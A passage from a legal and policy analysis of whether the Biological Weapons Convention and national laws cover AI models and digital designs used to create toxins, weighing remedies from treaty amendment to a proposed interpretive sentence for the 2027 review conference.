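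Prosecutors may not need to show that the model or the design is a prohibited item. The American statute also bans knowingly developing an agent for use as a weapon, attempting or conspiring to do so, and knowingly helping "a foreign state or any organization" do so. An engineer who built the custom model for a weapons programme could therefore be guilty of assisting it. Because the statute says "any organization", it also bans helping terrorist groups, which the promise on assistance in Article III does not cover.

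Rules that depend on lists can fail for technical reasons. In 2018 a US judge dismissed a charge of possessing ricin because the relevant provision referred to an outdated list. Congress later corrected the error, and VERTIC has published articles on the error and its correction.

Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 copies most of Article I's prohibitions and makes it a crime for individuals to break them, punishable by up to life imprisonment. British courts would therefore face the same doubts about whether a file is an agent or a program is equipment. They would probably be more reluctant than diplomats to read these terms broadly, because courts tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal offence in the defendant's favour. But the Act also prohibits development, so someone who used a model to choose a toxin for an attack could be guilty before making any.

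In 2001 Parliament banned transferring an agent or toxin when the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that someone is likely to keep or use it for non-peaceful purposes. "Reason to know" is easier to prove than knowledge, but the ban does not cover transferring a tool. That year Parliament also made it an offence to help foreigners develop biological weapons abroad, which could cover someone in Britain who supplied the custom model.

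Denmark's 2008 law deals with "biological substances, delivery systems and related materials" and lets the government regulate who possesses, makes or sells biological substances. Alexanian and colleagues report that the order under it requires permits and covers sequences associated with listed organisms' ability to cause disease. They discuss it as a control on synthetic DNA, not on data. But if "related materials" has the same meaning as in Resolution 1540, the law could also cover technology. It would then be the most likely of the three laws to apply to a private design file or a model tuned for weapons work, although a court would still have to decide whether the detailed rules covered either.

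### The objection from Article X

Iran and other developing countries have long argued that export controls can breach Article X. They joined a treaty that promised the fullest possible exchange, but a group of mostly wealthy exporters decides what they may buy, using lists that the developing countries did not negotiate. *BWC Article X*, by Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, describes cooperation under that article as an obligation, which supports the view that exporters may not treat it as optional. The parties have also agreed at review conferences that states should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes.

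AI strengthens this objection because a country without its own leading models may depend on foreign ones to design medicines, and it could lose access to them quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski write that when the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Countries with worse relations with the United States could reasonably expect no better treatment.

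Exporters reply that Article X protects only peaceful exchange, and that they cannot keep their promises under Article III without checking what a buyer intends. The Australia Group argues that effective controls provide the confidence that makes trade in sensitive items possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides on licences by considering, among other things, whether the stated use is appropriate, how much the item could contribute to a weapon, and the importing country's record on preventing the spread of weapons.

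The exporters are right that requiring a licence does not in itself breach Article X, but this does not justify every refusal. If they judge an importing country by its record, for example, a hospital could be denied a useful tool because of its government's behaviour. Refusing to supply a custom toxin model to a suspected weapons programme is easy to defend, but a general ban on exporting protein models would be much harder to reconcile with Article X. Most uses of these models are peaceful, and a weapons programme could already download many of the leading ones.

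## Whether the general wording is enough

Unlike an export list, Article I covers toxins that nobody has thought of yet. But it does not mention computers, and specialists disagree about whether the parties should add something about AI.

Much of the disagreement is about what kind of gap the treaty has. It has a gap in scope if a state can do something dangerous without breaking it, and a gap in enforcement if a state can break it without anyone finding out or being able to respond. New wording can close a gap in scope but does little to improve enforcement.

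The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *What will be the impact of AI on the bioweapons treaty?* warns that AI could help produce weapons very unlike those of the past, which might raise questions about the treaty's breadth. It argues that "an AI-augmented biological weapon is still a biological weapon" and that a definition based on intent should keep the treaty comprehensive. It expects more trouble with implementation. A person using an open design tool might find a dangerous protein without ever obtaining a known sequence or any physical material, which leaves export officials with little to control. This account of the enforcement problem is sound, but the article's answer on scope assumes that somebody has made a weapon.

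### The case for keeping the definition

Bijl and colleagues call the definition "resilient and future-proof" because it depends on purpose and needs no revision when a new technology appears. They think the treaty's critical weakness is that malicious intent is hard to prove and no system exists to verify compliance. They concede that a broad definition also lets states disagree about what counts as a biological weapon. They propose a shared, regularly updated view of which technologies are risky, with no change to the treaty.

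One proposal is to assess laboratories and production plants on four indicators: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Assessors would place a facility in one of four tiers on each indicator and could then average the results. Tier 1 means good practice throughout, while Tier 4 means strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence and could justify a formal investigation. The system is attractive partly for diplomatic reasons, since putting a laboratory in Tier 3 does not accuse its government of making weapons.

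The proposal assumes that missing safeguards can imply intent, which is doubtful. A well-funded weapons laboratory has good reason to protect its staff, and may have excellent safety plans and committees. Suppose it scores 1 each for oversight and negligence but 4 each for technical risk and transparency, an average of 2.5. An honest public health laboratory with little money might score 3, 3, 4 and 2 on the same measures. Its average of 3 would make it look worse than the weapons laboratory. Bijl and colleagues recognise that poorer countries may struggle to meet the standards, and that combining safety with security can blur the line between accidents and violations. Carelessness is also not a breach of Article I. Inspectors could use the tiers to decide where to look, but not to determine whether a state had complied.

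The indicators would also need adapting for AI. The technical indicator covers whether a team has dangerous agents and the facilities to contain them, and a team designing toxins on rented computers has neither. Oversight and transparency are easier to apply, because an assessor could ask who approved the design work and whether the team kept records. A common safety framework for AI biodesign, which Geoffrey Otim suggests in UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations*, could fill part of the gap. It would include different levels of access according to risk, guidelines on developers' responsibilities and expectations for audits.

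A state could keep a design tool, or pass it on, before anyone has made an agent. Bijl and colleagues' point that new kinds of weapon would still use biological agents does not help to decide whether the Convention covers the tool in that case.

### The case for widening it

In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, a paper written for an NTI competition, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) argue that new technology is outpacing the definition and creating an "accountability vacuum". They admire the general-purpose criterion but think the treaty focuses too much on disease. They describe two neglected threats: microbes that destroy materials, and cyberattacks on biological facilities.

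Some bacteria corrode steel pipes and concrete, and people might engineer them to do so faster. Borkar and colleagues want the parties to state that agents can include those that harm "inanimate entities". But Article I already covers a bacterium that a government grows to destroy an enemy's pipelines, because it refers to microbial agents without specifying what they must harm. Borkar and colleagues also mention a student team that set out in 2018 to engineer *E. coli* to recover copper from electronic waste and acknowledged that such a microbe could also damage working electronics. The purpose test permits developing the microbe for recycling, which is peaceful, but prohibits developing it for sabotage. The strongest argument for a gap is that the parties' declarations mention effects on humans, animals or plants, which a government might read as a complete list of targets.

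The proposed definition would also create a problem by describing an agent as something that "may cause harm". Article I contains no such condition, and the parties removed the word "harmful" from their own declarations in 2006.

In the first of the two kinds of cyberattack, a hacker breaks into a DNA synthesis company and alters an order to make DNA for a toxin. Borkar and colleagues call this a new "method of production" and say that the end product is a biological weapon. If so, Article I already covers the product, whatever the method of production. It is less certain whether Article I covers a toxin's gene on its own. The difficulty is tracing the hacker, which is a matter of enforcement.

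The other kind of attack does harm by cutting off the supply of a biological product. Their example is NotPetya, the malware that in 2017 halted Merck's production of critical vaccines for months and caused over $1.3 billion in damage. Nobody made or used a biological agent, so the attack falls outside Article I. It is hard to see why the article should cover it, since a treaty that treated NotPetya as a biological weapon would have to do the same with most ransomware that reached a hospital supplier.

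The revised definition of a weapon proposed by Borkar and colleagues matters more for AI. It adds "digital systems" and "computer code" to the second part of the definition, and it covers items designed to "enable the production or use" of agents for hostile purposes. Borkar and colleagues had cyberattacks in mind, but their wording would also cover an AI model that a weapons programme had tuned to design toxins. The convention's present text probably does not cover such a model.

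That would change the outcome in only a few cases, because a state that tunes a model for this purpose is probably already developing a weapon. One is a new government that finds the model on its predecessor's server and keeps it. That government is not developing anything, and the present ban on retaining does not cover the model. Another is a government that gives the model to a terrorist group. Resolution 1540 forbids this, but Article III forbids it only if the model is one of the items in Article I.

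New wording that extended the second limb to software would have its own risks, because that limb has no express exception for protective purposes. A defence laboratory might build a model that imitates an attacker to predict what it will have to defend against. This would lead to a repeat of the American argument over the replica germ bomb.

Borkar and colleagues present both definitions as clarifications that the parties could affirm at a review conference or a special meeting. A clarification would be enough for the microbes, which already fit the words of Article I. Covering stand-alone code designed to help produce an agent would require an amendment, because it would add a new item to the article's list.

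### Why purpose is hard to check

A purpose test is easiest to apply when the object itself suggests what it is for. A tonne of dried anthrax is strong evidence of a weapons purpose, because hardly anyone with a peaceful purpose would own it. A protein model is almost no evidence of purpose, since many peaceful laboratories have the same one. Inspectors also can't check whether the quantity fits a research plan, because one copy of a model can produce a single design or a million.

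The purpose of an AI biological design tool can also change from one prompt to the next. A laboratory could use the same model to work on a vaccine in the morning and a toxin in the afternoon. The evidence of purpose is therefore in the records of what people asked for, who ordered the work and who received the results. The government under suspicion holds those records, and it can delete them or run the model on an offline computer.

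Inspectors with enough powers could still make progress by checking a government's explanations against other evidence, as they did in Iraq, but the BWC has no inspectors. In 2022 its parties could not even agree on accusations about laboratories, which have freezers and inventories to examine, and a server would provide less evidence. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention* points out that the American proposal for AI verification could improve how the parties collect and compare information, but it cannot create a regime they have not agreed to.

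The gap is mostly in enforcement, and several specialist groups have set their priorities accordingly. Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, which presents a briefing note distributed in Geneva in August 2026, calls for an institution, a verification regime and a capacity to review science. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) stresses that the treaty's effectiveness has never depended on its text alone.

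Clearer wording could still help, because governments ask their own lawyers whether secret projects are legal, as the CIA did with the germ bomb. A lawyer advising on a toxin-design project can now argue that the convention doesn't apply until somebody enters a laboratory. An agreed statement that it can apply earlier would make that advice harder to give, though it would not stop a government that had already decided to cheat.

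### Four remedies

| Remedy | Legal force | What it takes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the 2027 declaration | Guides how to read Article I | Consensus | A failed attempt could weaken the case for coverage |
| Amendment under Article XI | Binds the states that accept it | Acceptance by a majority of parties | Different parties have different obligations |
| Science advisory mechanism | None on the meaning of Article I | Consensus to set it up | Governments ignore or water down its reports |
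| National definitions | Bind people under that country's law | Ordinary legislation | Definitions differ between countries |

An amendment is the only one of these options that could add software to the list of prohibited items. Any party can propose one. It takes effect for the parties that accept it once a majority, currently 95 of 189, has done so, and for each other party when that party accepts it. Meanwhile, states that haven't accepted it could argue that the original text allows whatever the amendment bans, since otherwise no amendment would have been needed. Its technical terms could also be out of date by the time enough governments had ratified it. Some analysts doubt that any new agreement is achievable. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on using AI to create such weapons "disconnected from reality".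 That may be too sweeping, but an amendment would take a great deal of work to close two or three narrow gaps.

A standing science advisory mechanism is the remedy closest to adoption. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) describes the plan as it stood in February. States would nominate experts, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 would do much of the work. Many delegations insisted that the experts be independent. Some delegates seemed to want the reports to contain conclusions and recommendations, while others had in mind a shorter summary of the differing views. A summary of differing views on whether AI design tools are dangerous would give governments very little to act on.

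The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends choosing topics flexibly and basing advice on "proactive input of the experts", so that scientists need not wait to be asked. Cassidy Nelson, one of UNIDIR's panellists, wants the parties to agree in advance that the first topic will be the convergence of AI and the life sciences, because AI models change in weeks while diplomatic cycles take years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* also suggests that such a body could assess AI in a structured way, as an alternative to both alarm and indifference.

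The InterAcademy Partnership (2024) ran a simulation of the mechanism in which experts considered AI's possible effects on biosecurity and cooperation, first together and then in two groups. They endorsed a report but did not try to write recommendations, the stage at which governments would be most likely to object.

Scientists can supply facts on which the legal answer depends, such as how much laboratory work a typical design still needs or whether a model tuned in a certain way has any plausible peaceful use, but they cannot decide what Article I means. Guthrie warns in his February report that how officials phrase a question strongly influences the advice they get. A scientific committee could give a useful answer about the peaceful uses of a particular kind of model, but it would have to guess at the law if delegates asked whether AI is "covered".

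If the Working Group fails to agree on its report, this remedy may be unavailable for some years. In *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), CBW Events reports that individual delegates had begun to wonder whether another forum, such as the Geneva Protocol, might serve better. The Protocol would be poorly suited to design tools because it bans the use of biological weapons but not their development, where the tools matter most.

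National definitions are the quickest remedy, because a government can adopt them alone and update them when the technology changes. A law could make it an offence to possess a model tuned for weapons work, or could regulate cloud laboratories, where customers run experiments remotely on automated equipment. The Bulletin's article on the treaty suggests that laws may need amending to cover access to these laboratories. But national law mainly restrains private people, and a government with a secret weapons programme is unlikely to prosecute its own scientists. National laws could eventually support a broader reading of the treaty if many parties adopted similar definitions and said that the BWC required them, but a handful of differing laws would not be enough.

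### A sentence for the 2027 declaration

Additional understandings are among the purposes of a review conference that Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review*, set out. The parties already have a general sentence to build on, the one about new science that the BWC Seventh Review Conference repeated in 2011. A more specific sentence for 2027 might read:

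> The Conference reaffirms that Article I applies to all relevant scientific and technological developments. It understands that designing a biological agent or toxin for other than prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes, by any method, including artificial intelligence, is developing it, even if the agent or toxin does not yet exist.

This wording interprets the verb "develop" and adds nothing to the list of prohibited items, so the parties could adopt it without amending the convention. A defence ministry that used a model to design toxins for an attack and stored the designs could no longer argue that it had only done research, or that there was no breach until a laboratory made a toxin. The wording would still allow a genuine defence laboratory to predict an enemy's toxins, because that work has a protective purpose.

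The sentence would not make the design file a biological agent or the model a piece of equipment. A new government that found a tuned model on an old server could still keep it, and handing the model to terrorists would still not count as a prohibited transfer under Article III. It is also doubtful whether the sentence would cover training the model, because someone who builds a design tool has not necessarily designed an agent. The sentence would provide no new way to find out what a laboratory was doing or why.

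The proposed sentence might have one controversial consequence. Suppose scientists design a few toxins only to tell ministers whether an AI-designed weapon is feasible. Under the present text, this is probably not development if the ministers have not decided to have a weapon. Under the proposed sentence it might be, since assessing whether to acquire a weapon is hardly a peaceful purpose. Some governments might welcome the stricter rule, but those with secret threat assessment programmes would want to know its exact limits.

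The main difficulty is reaching consensus. The sentence would normally go in the declaration's article-by-article review. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) recounts that the parties dropped this review in 2022 because they could not agree on its contents. They could reduce the risk of losing the sentence in the same way by adopting it as a separate decision, since they kept the decisions in 2022 when they dropped the declaration. The sentence would still count as an agreement on interpretation, whichever part of the document contained it.

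Proposing the sentence and failing could do some harm. A government accused of designing weapons on a computer might cite the rejection as evidence that the parties did not think Article I covered such work. That argument would be weak if one or two delegations had blocked the text for unrelated reasons, but stronger if many had spoken against it. Supporters would be wise to gauge the opposition privately before proposing the sentence.

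### Whether naming AI would exclude other technologies

Delegates who prefer "technology-agnostic" language could make a legal argument for it. Lawyers often infer that a text which names one thing excludes the things it does not name. If the parties declared that designing a toxin with AI counts as development, a government that had designed one with conventional chemistry software might claim that the declaration did not apply. A government might also dispute whether its software was AI, because people have used the term for very different systems over the years.

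Past declarations are good evidence that the Convention can cover a science the parties have not named. The parties introduced their lists of sciences with "inter alia", meaning "among other things", and did not name genome studies until 1996. It would be absurd to conclude that a weapon based on genome studies had been lawful until then. The parties also kept affirming that Article I applied to all relevant developments, so it is very difficult to treat the named sciences as a complete list.

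The reply is incomplete because those declarations named sciences as sources of concern, while a sentence saying that a certain activity counts as development has a more definite legal effect, so its limits would matter more. The proposed sentence should therefore begin by reaffirming the general rule, and it needs the words "by any method, including" so that it covers AI, older software and a scientist working with a pencil.

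They would also answer the worry that no list could capture everything, which led the parties to abandon their list of sciences in 2006. But once the parties have named AI, they may find it hard to remove, as Pearson warned about the sciences, and delegations may ask for their own additions at every later conference. The parties could avoid this by leaving out "including artificial intelligence". The sentence would have the same legal effect, since "any method" already includes AI, and it might be easier to adopt. But it would no longer plainly alert the officials, lawyers and scientists who work with these tools, who may never have considered that a design on a computer could breach the Convention.
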